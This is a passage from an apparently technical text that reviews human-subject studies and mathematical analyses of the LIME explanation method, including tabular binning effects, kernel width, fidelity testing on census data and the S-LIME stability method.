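Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier to test whether explanations would expose it. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

The subjects were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority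 whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible feature.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise in mentions of snow is too large to be chance. But every student saw the explanations, so we can't separate their effect from that of looking at the photographs again or hearing the same questions twice, which may itself have suggested to them that something was wrong. Twelve students had already named snow without help, so some of the others might have noticed it on a second look. A control group that saw the ten photographs twice without explanations would have isolated the effect of the explanations. The study also had no sound classifier for comparison, so trust could have fallen because students judged this classifier better or because seeing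 how any classifier works would lower their confidence.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the experiment with control groups. They assigned 242 people to eight groups and measured whether people could predict the classifier's output on new photographs, instead of asking whether they trusted it. Six groups trained with explanations from different attribution methods, one trained without explanations, and one trained with heatmaps that marked eye-catching regions regardless of the classifier. No group saw explanations during the tests, so an explanation could not give the answer away. Half of the classifier's predictions were wrong, so recognizing the animals did not help people predict its output.

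In the last of three tests, people who had trained without explanations predicted 62.9% of the outputs correctly, and those who had trained with the irrelevant heatmaps predicted 61.4%. Accuracy was 84.1% with Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internal activations, and 78.1% with occlusion, the gray-square method. Over the three tests, these two methods and one other were significantly better than no explanation. LIME was not one of the six methods, but occlusion relies on the same kind of evidence. The result therefore makes it more likely that the 27 students were helped by the explanations and not just by the second look.

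The benefit depended on the task. Some methods also helped people learn how a classifier distinguished two families of leaves, but none helped with a classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps showed people where to look but not what to look for, which helps little when the highlighted regions look nearly the same on both animals. In the husky experiment, by contrast, a highlighted patch of snow is enough to show what the classifier relies on.

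### Choosing examples, choosing classifiers and deleting words

Someone who has to judge a whole model can look at only a few explanations. SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced with LIME, selects a small set that covers as many important features as possible. (SP stands for "submodular pick".) It first runs LIME on every available document and stores the absolute values of the coefficients in a table W, with a row i for each document and a column j for each word. The importance of a word is

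Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ),

so a word that matters in many documents counts for more. The value of a set of documents is the total importance of all words that appear in at least one of their explanations. SP-LIME starts with the most valuable document and keeps adding the one that increases the total most, until it reaches the number that the user is willing to read. This shortcut always achieves at least 63% of the best possible total.

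For example, suppose one document's explanation contains "Posting" and "Host", a second contains "Posting", "Host" and "Re", and a third contains only "church", all with coefficients of 1. "Posting" and "Host" each appear in two explanations and have an importance of √2, or about 1.41, while the other two words have an importance of 1. The second document's words have the highest total importance, 3.83, so SP-LIME picks it first. It picks the third document next because "church" is new, while the first document's words are already covered, even though their total importance is higher.

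The method doesn't transfer directly to photographs because the twelfth patch of one photograph has no counterpart in another, whereas the word "Posting" is the same feature in every message. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing patches by properties such as their colors, but left this for later work.

In a test of SP-LIME, crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose between the two newsgroup classifiers from the previous section, the original and a version with many of the misleading words removed. The edited version did worse on held-out messages but better on new web pages. The workers knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each worker saw both classifiers' explanations of six messages side by side, with up to six words per explanation, and picked the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. There were four conditions of a hundred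 workers each, which paired either LIME or the greedy word-deletion method with either SP or random selection of messages.

Workers were good at identifying the better classifier in all four conditions. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better with SP selection than with random selection. The task suited word-based explanations, though, because the better classifier differed from the other in lacking words that look irrelevant to religion. The result is weaker evidence that explanations help people spot flaws involving plausible words.

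In another experiment, workers tried to repair the original classifier. Ten people each saw ten explanations of ten words apiece and marked the words that the classifier should not use. For each person, the researchers retrained the classifier without the words that person had marked. They showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. Accuracy on the web pages, which the workers never saw, improved over the rounds, more so with SP selection than with random selection. On average, a sequence of three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work and removed 200 words with SP selection, compared with 157 with random selection.

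This experiment is stronger evidence of usefulness than a change in stated trust, because the researchers measured the outcome on data from outside the experiment. Workers without training were able to use LIME's explanations to improve a classifier. But all the workers used LIME, so we can't tell whether they would have done as well with a plain list of the words that best separate the two newsgroups in the training data.

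### Predicting what a model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested LIME and four other methods by asking people to predict the outputs of two models. One model classified movie reviews, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 responses.

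Hase and Bansal used two kinds of test. In forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, predicted its output for new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then repeated the predictions. In counterfactual simulation, participants saw an input with the model's output and predicted the model's output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original and then with one. Hase and Bansal balanced the model's correct and incorrect outputs so that participants could not succeed by guessing the true label.

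LIME raised participants' accuracy on the census records by 11.25 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8.8 points, from an average starting level of about 71%. On movie reviews the gain was 0.99 points, with a margin of 9.6. No other method produced a clear gain on either kind of data when the two tests were combined. However, each participant made predictions first without explanations and then with them, and Colin and colleagues object that practice alone could raise the scores. Practice is unlikely to account for all of the 11 points, since participants who used other methods had the same practice and gained much less. Chance is harder to rule out, because with ten combinations of method and data, there is about a 13% probability of at least one p-value as low as the census result's 0.014 even if no explanation has any effect.

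In one of the failures on text, the model rated a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive, but switched to negative when several words changed. LIME's explanation of the original review listed five words, including three of those that changed, but each had a coefficient below 0.04 in size, while the intercept was 0.91. The surrogate's prediction would have stayed positive even with all five words removed, so a participant who trusted it would have predicted no change.

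Across all methods, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings from participants went with more accurate predictions. Participants gave LIME some of the highest ratings, 4.8 out of 7 on text and 5.4 on census records, but its explanations helped them only with the census records.

Other studies have reached different conclusions about LIME, partly because they gave people different tasks. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) reports that the 2018 study introducing Anchors, which explains predictions with rules, found that these rules helped people predict a model's output more than LIME did. Hase and Bansal found the opposite on tabular data, but they note that, unlike the 2018 study, they required participants to answer every item and balanced correct and incorrect outputs. In *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with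 Explainable AI* (2024), explanations from LIME and two other methods each improved people's accuracy at guessing a detector's output by at least 12.9%. However, people saw each explanation together with the text it explained, so the highlighted words may have given away the answer.

None of these studies controlled how accurate the explanations were. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by simulating both the AI and its explanations. They showed 200 people curves in which a peak or a valley in one short stretch determined the class, hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap highlighted part of each curve, and the researchers set its overlap with the decisive stretch to 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, each participant predicted 20 more classifications without it.

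| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Mean accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, but the two groups at 70% and below did little better than chance, and nobody in them scored above 75%. Even with perfect heatmaps, many participants stayed near chance while others did very well, so a faithful explanation doesn't guarantee that its reader will understand the model. The heatmap percentages describe position, so they can't be converted into a minimum R² for LIME's surrogate.

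### Confidence and over-trust

People's confidence is not a reliable measure of whether an explanation has helped them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4, an older language model, would answer follow-up questions. When they could read the model's own explanations, which involve no surrogate, their mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In the hate-speech study, people guessed better with LIME's explanations but were less confident, at 3.0 compared with 3.6 without them.

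Experts can be overconfident too. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicted income from census data. Five used SHAP, a package that computes attributions based on Shapley values, and six used a model designed to be readable without a separate explanation. The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Only four participants noticed this fault. One who did not said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of six issues, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

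Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts relabeled so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident in the model than the others, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the model or the tool, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment. Only 5.6% of all participants could accurately describe what the scores in the charts for single predictions meant. LIME was not part of the study, but its bar charts also show scores whose meaning depends on settings that the reader doesn't see. Every participant had a tool, so the study cannot show that the tools caused the over-trust, only that they often failed to prevent it.

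*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six ways of displaying explanations of biased models, including those of LIME, SHAP and Anchors, and found that trust was lower where comprehension was higher. Lower trust is appropriate for a biased model, as it was for the classifier that recognized wolves by the snow.

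## LIME on tables of numbers: what the coefficients measure

LIME can delete a word from a text or paint over a patch of an image, but most models that take tables as input need a value in every column. To perturb the applicant's age in a loan application, for example, LIME has to replace it with another age. The Python package uses training data to choose the replacement values. The interpretable feature is a range, such as "age between 28 and 37".

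### How the package perturbs a row

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default procedure for columns of continuous numbers and analyzes it mathematically.

1. The package cuts each column at its quartiles. This gives four bins that each hold about a quarter of the training data. It records the mean and standard deviation of the values in each bin.
2. For every perturbed row, it picks one bin at random in each column.
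3. It draws a value from a truncated Gaussian, which is a bell curve with the bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges.
4. It writes a 1 in the mask if the bin is the same as the original row's bin, and a 0 otherwise.
5. It sends the values to the black box, weights each row by how many 1s its mask contains, and fits a linear surrogate to the masks, as it does for text.

For a categorical column such as occupation, the package randomly draws a category according to its frequency in the training data and records a 1 if it matches the original category. It again generates 5,000 perturbed copies by default. The LIME documentation describes an option to split each numeric column into ten bins instead of four.

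In text, a 1 in the mask means that the word is still there, but in a table it means only that the new value falls in the same bin as the old one. An applicant's age can change from 29 to 36 in a perturbed row and still get a 1.

The package also draws each column's values independently, so the perturbed rows lose any correlation between columns. If a table lists height in both centimeters and inches, the two heights will fall in different quartiles in three perturbed rows out of four. A row can also combine an age of 19 with thirty years of work experience. The black box has to make predictions for such rows, and LIME uses those predictions to fit the surrogate.

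### The formula behind a coefficient

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficients settle on fixed values, as they do for text and photographs, and derived a formula for them. The values depend only on the black box, the bins that contain the original row, and LIME's settings. If the kernel is so wide that all rows count equally, the formula for a feature with p bins is

coefficient = p/(p − 1) × (mean output when the feature is in the original row's bin − mean output over all perturbed rows).

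Suppose an applicant's income is in the top quartile. The black box's output averages 0.6 over the perturbed rows with top-quartile incomes and 0.4 over all rows. With p = 4, the coefficient is 4/3 × (0.6 − 0.4), or about 0.27. The factor of 4/3 is needed because the overall mean includes the top quartile. The rows in the other three quartiles average 0.33, and 0.6 − 0.33 gives the same 0.27. The same formula with p = 2 applies to photographs, where a patch is either kept or removed.

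The income coefficient compares the model's predictions for one quartile of incomes with its predictions for the other three, averaged over random values in every other column. It doesn't measure how the prediction would change if this applicant earned slightly more.

The proof assumes that the black box's output is bounded, that the original row lies within the range of the training data, and that LIME skips feature selection and the small ridge penalty. As with text, the proof also requires far more perturbed copies than the default of 5,000. For a table with ten columns it requires over 10¹⁶, so the evidence that 5,000 are enough comes from experiments. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on linear models with ten and twenty columns, and the coefficients clustered around the predicted values.

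### How far the default kernel reaches

The wide-kernel formula would tell us little about everyday use if the default kernel were narrow. The weight of a perturbed row is

exp(−k / (2ν²)),

where k is the number of columns in which its bin differs from the original's and ν is the kernel width. For a table with d columns, Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d). A row that differs in every column then has a weight of exp(−1/1.5), or 0.51.

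The released software uses a different default width. Its documentation gives 0.75 × √d, and a public copy of the source file, *lime tabular*, computes the same value. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) also reports this value from the code. With this width, a row that differs in every column has weight exp(−1/1.125), or about 0.41. The theorem still applies because it covers any width.

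The default is hardly local with either width. A perturbed row has a one in four chance of falling in the original's bin in a given column. In a table with ten columns, the average row matches the original in two or three of them, and only about one row in a million matches in all ten. Weighting rows by distance with the kernel barely changes this, and the effect shrinks as the number of columns grows. Rows that match in a given column make up 25% of the total without the kernel. With the default kernel, they carry 34% of the weight in a table with two columns, 28% with five, 27% with ten and 26% with twenty.

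A much narrower kernel causes other problems. As ν approaches zero, only rows that match in every column keep any weight. Their masks consist entirely of 1s, so there is no variation to fit and every coefficient goes to zero. At intermediate widths, coefficients can change sign, as they do for text. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, halved the width on a set of German credit records and saw 20% of the coefficients switch sign. To avoid these problems, Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a wide kernel, and they find the default satisfactory. Knab and colleagues list several methods for choosing the width automatically, including OptiLIME, which balances stability against fidelity.

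Users can also turn off binning, so that the surrogate uses the values themselves, measured in standard deviations. Stadler and colleagues prefer this because binning discards information and, in their view, doesn't generally make the result easier to interpret. But LIME still isn't local with the default kernel width. For example, if the package draws values around the original row with the training data's standard deviations and there are ten columns, the weighted values in each column still have 92% of the original standard deviation.

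### Linear models and the edges of bins

If the black box is linear, its own coefficients are a standard for checking LIME's. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's coefficient for a feature is then

λ × (mean sampled value in the original row's bin − average of the means in the other bins),

where λ is the model's coefficient. The kernel width drops out completely. Because the result is proportional to λ, doubling the model's reliance on a feature doubles its attribution, which is what a user would hope for. The multiplier in parentheses, however, depends entirely on the bins.

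Take a feature whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a black box that adds 0.01 to its output per unit.

| Value in the original row | Mean of its bin | Average of the other three means | LIME's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25 | 12.5 | 62.5 | −0.50 |
| 25 to 50 | 37.5 | 54.2 | −0.17 |
| 50 to 75 | 62.5 | 45.8 | +0.17 |
| 75 to 100 | 87.5 | 37.5 | +0.50 |

Rows with values of 26 and 49 get the same coefficient, even though the black box's outputs for them differ by 0.23. The outputs for 49 and 51 differ by only 0.02, but those rows get coefficients of opposite sign. Two nearly identical loan applicants could therefore receive contradictory explanations if the median age falls between theirs.

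This holds for any black box, linear or not, because the procedure uses only the original row's bins. Garreau and von Luxburg checked it on a nonlinear model of wine quality. They explained the prediction for one wine, then for others drawn at random from the same bins, and the explanations were the same apart from sampling noise. They suggest that the jumps at bin edges may account for earlier reports that LIME explains similar inputs very differently. Using ten bins makes the jumps smaller. In the example, the coefficients on either side of 50 become −0.06 and +0.06.

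The choice of bins can also reduce a feature's coefficient to zero. With five bins in the example, the middle bin has a mean of 50, which is also the average for the other four, so the coefficient is zero however large λ is. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a linear model of ten features. For the same model and row, LIME gave clearly nonzero coefficients with four bins, but nearly all of them vanished with five.

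Even with the default four bins, LIME can miss a model's reliance on a feature if the feature is skewed, as incomes usually are. Suppose the sampled incomes in the four quartiles average $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $120,000. The first, second and fourth quartiles together also average $60,000, so for every applicant in the third quartile, LIME would give income a coefficient of about zero even if a linear model relied on it.

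Garreau and von Luxburg's *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) had earlier found a similar cancellation in a simplified version of LIME that measured the actual distance between rows. The black box was 10 times one feature minus 10 times another. At a width of 1, LIME gave the two features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, and at a width of 0.53 the second coefficient disappeared. In the default procedure, the bins can make a linear model's coefficient disappear in this way, but the width can't. In both versions, the size of a coefficient is a poor guide to the model's slope.

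### Features the model ignores

If a black box never uses a feature, LIME's coefficient for it tends to zero as the number of perturbed rows grows. Garreau and von Luxburg proved this for every bounded model. The result holds because LIME samples each column separately, so an unused feature's bin is unrelated to the features the black box does use, and the average output is the same whether or not the unused feature is in its original bin. Separate sampling creates impossible rows, but it also prevents LIME from attributing a used feature's effect to an unused feature correlated with it.

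The guarantee covers only features that the model never uses. Amoukou and Brunel studied a model whose output depends on one pair of features when a separate feature is negative, and on a different pair when it is positive. In a row where the separate feature is negative, the second pair has no effect, yet LIME gave nonzero scores to features from both pairs.

If a model uses one of two formulas depending on whether a particular feature is negative or positive, LIME's samples mix the two. LIME draws that feature at random along with the others, so when both signs are equally common, about half the perturbed rows use a different formula from the row being explained. In a table with six columns, the default kernel gives 52% of the weight to rows that use the same formula as that row and 48% to the others. If each formula depends on a different feature but uses it in the same way, the feature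 that determines this prediction would get almost the same coefficient as the one that has no effect on it.

### Decision trees

A decision tree is made entirely of such switches. It divides the input space into boxes and returns one value for each. LIME's explanation of a sum of functions is the sum of their explanations, so we only need to work out what LIME does with a single box.

Suppose a black box returns 1 if income and age are both in their top quartiles, and 0 otherwise. The table has ten columns, and the other eight don't matter. At the default width, the formula gives these coefficients:

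| Original row | Black box | "Income" | "Age" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and age both in the top quartile | 1 | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| Only income in the top quartile | 0 | +0.24 | −0.09 |
| Neither in the top quartile | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

The middle row applies to a young applicant with a high income. Changing only the income would not alter this applicant's prediction, because age already rules out a 1. Yet LIME gives "income" a coefficient of +0.24, nearly as high as for an applicant who satisfies both conditions. The coefficient is correct as an average over the table, where high incomes do raise the output, but it is misleading as an explanation of this prediction.

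The kernel can't correct the error because it counts only how many columns differ, not by how much. It treats an age just below the top quartile and an age in the lowest quartile as equally far from the box. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same artefact in a tree trained on a function with a single bump. They used LIME to explain two points that were far from the bump but within its range on one feature. LIME gave that feature a large coefficient, although the tree was flat around both points. They suggest that a distance based on actual values might help.

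They also expect these artefacts to be less visible in tables with many columns, because a row is less likely to line up with a box. But visibility depends on how many features define the box, not how many columns the table has. The box above uses two features, and the artefact is plain in a table with ten. If a box has five conditions, each met by one quartile, the artefact shrinks, but so do the other coefficients. Even a row that meets all five conditions gets only about 0.005 for each feature, because few perturbed rows meet the other four. The coefficients of a shape in a photograph shrink for the same reason when the shape crosses several patches.

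Averaging the trees in a random forest may blur their individual artefacts, but it doesn't systematically cancel them. Garreau and von Luxburg also found artefacts in models built from Gaussian kernels, whose output rises near certain points and is flat elsewhere.

### Binning a column before the model sees it

Data pipelines often put numbers into bins before a model receives them, such as by grouping ages into decades. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) compared how binning affects LIME and Kernel SHAP, a related tool that estimates Shapley values by regression.

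Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, then kept it fixed. In six versions of the experiment, Patel replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin before giving it to the forest. The versions used three, five or ten bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people. With three bins of equal width, for example, every age below about 41 became 29.2. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people each time and recorded how far age's attribution moved from its value with the original ages.

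Patel turned off LIME's own quartile bins in the main experiment because they would have grouped the original ages too. Both tools rely on random samples, so their attributions vary between runs even when the data and model stay the same. Patel measured this variation by rerunning each tool on the original ages with different random seeds. The table shows the median change in the attribution of age, divided by the tool's typical change between reruns.

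| Bins for age | Kernel SHAP | LIME | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

Kernel SHAP's attributions changed by more than its own noise in all six versions, while LIME's did so in only two. A ratio below 1 means that someone who compared two ordinary LIME explanations couldn't tell the effect of binning from chance. Binning could still have affected LIME, because the comparisons between original and binned ages used the same random draws, while the reruns used different ones.

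The forest's predictions barely changed, but depending on the version, 45% to 94% of people had a large change in Kernel SHAP's attribution of age with no change in predicted class. A change counted as large if it exceeded 95% of the changes between reruns. The order of the features was much steadier, and for both tools the median overlap between the top three features before and after binning was 100%. Binning therefore matters more to a reader who wants to know how much age counted than to one who wants a shortlist of features.

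LIME's smaller response isn't necessarily a strength, because its intercept can absorb a change in the output. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so any such change has to show up in them. LIME was also noisier than Kernel SHAP. After Patel put both tools on a common scale, LIME's attribution of age moved about five times as much between reruns.

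Patel offers a third possibility, that LIME's straight line averages over the steps that binning creates. The default kernel is wide enough to make this plausible. With binning off, the package by default draws ages around the mean of the training data, and with 12 columns the kernel narrows their spread by only about 7%. LIME therefore fits the line over most of the range of ages, so the slope should hardly change when steps replace a smooth trend. Patel proposes repeating the experiment with narrower kernels. If this explanation is right, the effect of binning should appear once the neighborhood is narrower than a bin.

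LIME's fidelity score did not reflect any of this. Its median R² was 0.545 with the original ages and stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in all six versions, including the one in which age's attribution moved by three times the noise. With LIME's quartile bins turned on, the median for the original ages rose to 0.623, which still leaves more than a third of the weighted variation unexplained.

The study covers one column of one dataset and one type of model, so its ratios won't carry over to other cases. Patel's advice to check whether the quartile bins were on when comparing LIME explanations doesn't depend on those ratios. The coefficient for age compares one quartile of ages with the other three when the bins are on, and is a slope per standard deviation of age when they are off. The two coefficients can differ in size, and even in sign, for the same person and the same forest.

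## Testing LIME on census records: fidelity, realistic samples and repeatability

LIME's R² score is an average over all its perturbed copies, so it can look good even when the surrogate is wrong about the one input the user asked about. It also doesn't show whether the copies were realistic or whether a second run would give the same explanation. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured these properties separately, first on artificial data and then on census records.

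### Measuring the three properties

Burger measures fidelity by the average squared gap between the two models:

D = average of (g(x) − f(x))² over a stated distribution of inputs.

Here f(x) is the black box's probability and g(x) is the surrogate's output, so D is zero when the two agree everywhere. The distribution has to be stated because the same surrogate can score well on one set of inputs and badly on another. It can differ from the distribution used to generate the surrogate's training samples.

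A value of D is hard to judge by itself. A D of 0.02 would be poor for a black box whose output hardly varies and good for one that swings between 0 and 1. Burger therefore adds a skill score, which compares the surrogate with a constant guess, the black box's average output over the fitting samples:

skill = 1 − D(surrogate) / D(constant guess).

A skill of 1 means the surrogate agrees exactly with the black box, 0 means it is no better than the constant, and a negative value means it is worse. In the "not good" example, the equal-weight surrogate is off by 0.15 on every mask, so its D is 0.0225. Guessing 0.5 every time gives a D of 0.065, so the skill is 0.65. This equals the surrogate's R², which is the same comparison calculated on the samples used for fitting. Burger instead uses fresh samples and scores different regions separately.

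Neither number involves real outcomes. A surrogate that reproduces all of a black box's mistakes has perfect fidelity.

To assess perturbation validity, Burger distinguishes impossible inputs from unusual ones. An input is impossible if it breaks a stated limit, for example by giving an age below zero. It is unusual if it lies far from the real data, even if no limit rules it out. Stability is measured by how far the coefficients move, and how often the top feature changes, when the sampling is repeated or altered.

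### Errors close to the explained point

The artificial data consisted of 2,000 points in two interlocking crescents, and the black box was a small neural network trained to tell the crescents apart. Burger picked 50 locations where the network's output was between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each one, Burger drew 3,000 samples with Gaussian noise, fitted a logistic regression as the surrogate, and tested it on 4,500 new samples from the same distribution.

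| Distance from the explained point | Share of samples | Squared disagreement (D) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All samples | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The surrogate and the network disagreed twice as much close to the explained point as they did overall. The overall figure mostly reflects distant samples, because noise with a standard deviation of 1 in two dimensions puts only 4.3% of samples within 0.3 of the center. The surrogate was off by 0.19 on average at the explained points, where the network's output was about 0.5. Someone who saw only the overall skill of 0.74 would have thought the explanation much better there than it was.

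The test was hard for the surrogate because a classifier's output tends to change fastest at the boundary between classes. The surrogate also had no kernel to give nearby samples more weight. A narrow kernel would probably have reduced the error near the center, but LIME's default kernel for tables would have made little difference because it is so wide. The numbers are specific to this setup, but any average over a wide neighborhood can hide the same problem.

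### Impossible and unusual census records

Burger's other tests used the same 1994 US census data as Patel's study of binning. One test used five numeric columns: age, education level, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. Burger used three methods to generate 5,000 samples around each of 250 records.

Adding independent Gaussian noise to each column broke a physical limit in 72.9% of samples, mostly by making capital gains or losses negative. Most people have zero in both columns, and symmetric noise makes each zero negative half the time, so the chance that at least one becomes negative is 1 − ½ × ½, or 75%. Noise that preserved the correlations between columns did no better, at 73.2%. The third method drew complete records from the 150 most similar people in the training data and never broke a limit.

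Noise that preserves correlations produces fewer unusual combinations of values when features are strongly correlated. Burger tested this on breast tumor measurements, using a detector set to flag roughly a tenth of real cases as unusual. For a tumor's radius and perimeter, which are almost perfectly correlated, the detector flagged 66.4% of combinations produced by independent noise and 11.7% of those produced by correlated noise. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, the rates were 7.5% and 7.3%.

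Burger then tested LIME's own sampler, which draws each column separately, on six columns: age, working hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship. Only 0.2% of its samples broke a physical limit. The six columns leave out capital gains and losses, so this result doesn't show that LIME's sampler is safer than the Gaussian noise in the first test. Ages and working hours are usually far enough above zero that noise seldom makes them negative, and LIME takes its categories from the training data.

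However, a detector based on distance from the 15 nearest real records flagged 35.9% of LIME's samples as unusual, compared with 10.1% of real records that Burger had set aside and 4.2% of records resampled from the neighborhood of the explained person. LIME's samples can, for example, pair "husband" with "never married", a combination that violates no physical limit.

Unusual samples are a poor basis for an explanation meant to cover ordinary people, though someone testing a model's robustness may want them. They also create a security problem because, as Patel notes, a model can be built to mislead explainers that rely on artificial inputs.

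### Different explanations with the same fidelity

To see how sampling affects the explanation, Burger trained a random forest on the six columns and explained its prediction for each of 250 people. The reference method resampled complete records from each person's 150 nearest neighbors. Other versions repeated this draw or shuffled columns within the sample, which keeps each column's values but breaks the links between columns. All versions used 1,500 samples and LIME's usual linear fit, with binning turned off. Burger tested each surrogate on the 50 people most similar to the person being explained, taken from a separate part of the data.

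| Samples | Squared disagreement (D) | Error at the explained record | Top feature differs from reference | Flagged as unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records (reference) | 0.0064 | 0.043 | – | 4.2% |
| Real records, drawn again | 0.0064 | 0.044 | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Numeric columns shuffled | 0.0064 | 0.034 | 16.4% | 4.4% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 20.4% | 4.8% |
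| LIME's own sampler | 0.0172 | 0.089 | 90.0% | 35.9% |

Shuffling the columns changed the top feature for 16% to 20% of people, while fidelity barely changed. Part of this was chance, since redrawing the same kind of sample changed the top feature for 8%. At the explained record itself, the surrogates fitted to shuffled columns were slightly more accurate than the reference.

Surrogates can disagree in this way when features overlap. In the census data, nearly everyone listed as a husband is also married. Suppose one surrogate adds 0.3 for "married" and 0.1 for "husband", and another adds 0.1 and 0.3. Both add 0.4 for a married man and nothing for a single man, so they score the same in a test on such people, even though their top features differ. Shuffling creates unmarried husbands, who rarely appear in a test on real people, and the black box's output for them can show which coefficient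 should be larger.

Burger points to another reason, which applies even without overlap. If the black box is nonlinear or its features interact, no linear surrogate can match it everywhere, and the best fit changes with the samples. The coefficient of "good" in "not good" changed sign for this reason. Two surrogates can rank features differently and fit equally well, but a user who sees only one ranking can't tell that the other exists.

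LIME's own sampler did clearly worse. Its D of 0.0172 corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.13 in probability, compared with 0.08 for the reference, and 18% of its surrogates' outputs for the test records fell below 0 or above 1. But the experiment doesn't show why, because the sampler differs from the reference in several ways. It draws from the whole training set instead of the nearest 150 people, replaces real numeric values with Gaussian noise, and samples each column independently. The test records also resembled the reference's samples, which favored the reference.

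Shuffling values among 150 similar people broke the links between columns with almost no loss of fidelity, which suggests that broken links aren't enough to cause the damage. But this is much milder than mixing columns across the whole population. Testing complete records resampled from the full training set, and then the same records shuffled, would separate the effect of a wide neighborhood from that of broken links.

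### Reducing random variation

The 8% in Burger's table came from random sampling alone, and the variation can be larger. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on a single prediction about a breast tumor, with 1,000 copies per run, and asked for the top five features. Only three features appeared in every run.

The simplest way to make LIME's explanations more repeatable is to use more copies. Random error in the coefficients falls with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many. Running time rises in proportion, which matters when the black box is slow. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, found that a limit of 20 seconds allowed only about 100 copies for a large image classifier, and three runs of that size gave visibly different explanations. Some variation remains even with 5,000 copies. In Patel's census experiment,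 the typical rank correlation between two LIME runs was 0.944, compared with 0.997 for Kernel SHAP.

#### S-LIME: deciding when to stop

S-LIME chooses the number of copies automatically. It builds the explanation along the Lasso path, which at each step adds the feature most correlated with what the surrogate hasn't yet explained.

1. S-LIME starts with, say, 1,000 copies and finds the two strongest candidates for the next place.
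2. It estimates how much the gap between their correlations would vary if it drew new copies.
3. If the gap is large enough that the order would very probably survive a new draw, it accepts the leader and moves on.
4. If not, it calculates how many copies it would need, draws them, and starts again.
5. It stops when it has enough features or reaches a maximum number of copies.

The formula in step 4 is n′ = n × (Z_required / Z_observed)², where Z is the gap divided by its estimated random error. If 1,000 copies give a Z of 0.8 and the test requires 1.645, S-LIME needs about 4,200 copies.

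On the tumor data, Zhou and colleagues measured the overlap between runs (the number of features in both explanations divided by the number in either). The average overlap for the top feature was 0.61 with LIME and 1.0 with S-LIME. For the top five features, it was 0.59 with LIME and 0.85 with S-LIME. The gain was larger for a network that predicted sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, a total of 600 features. For one patient, the overlap of the top five rose from 0.18 with LIME to 0.78 with S-LIME.

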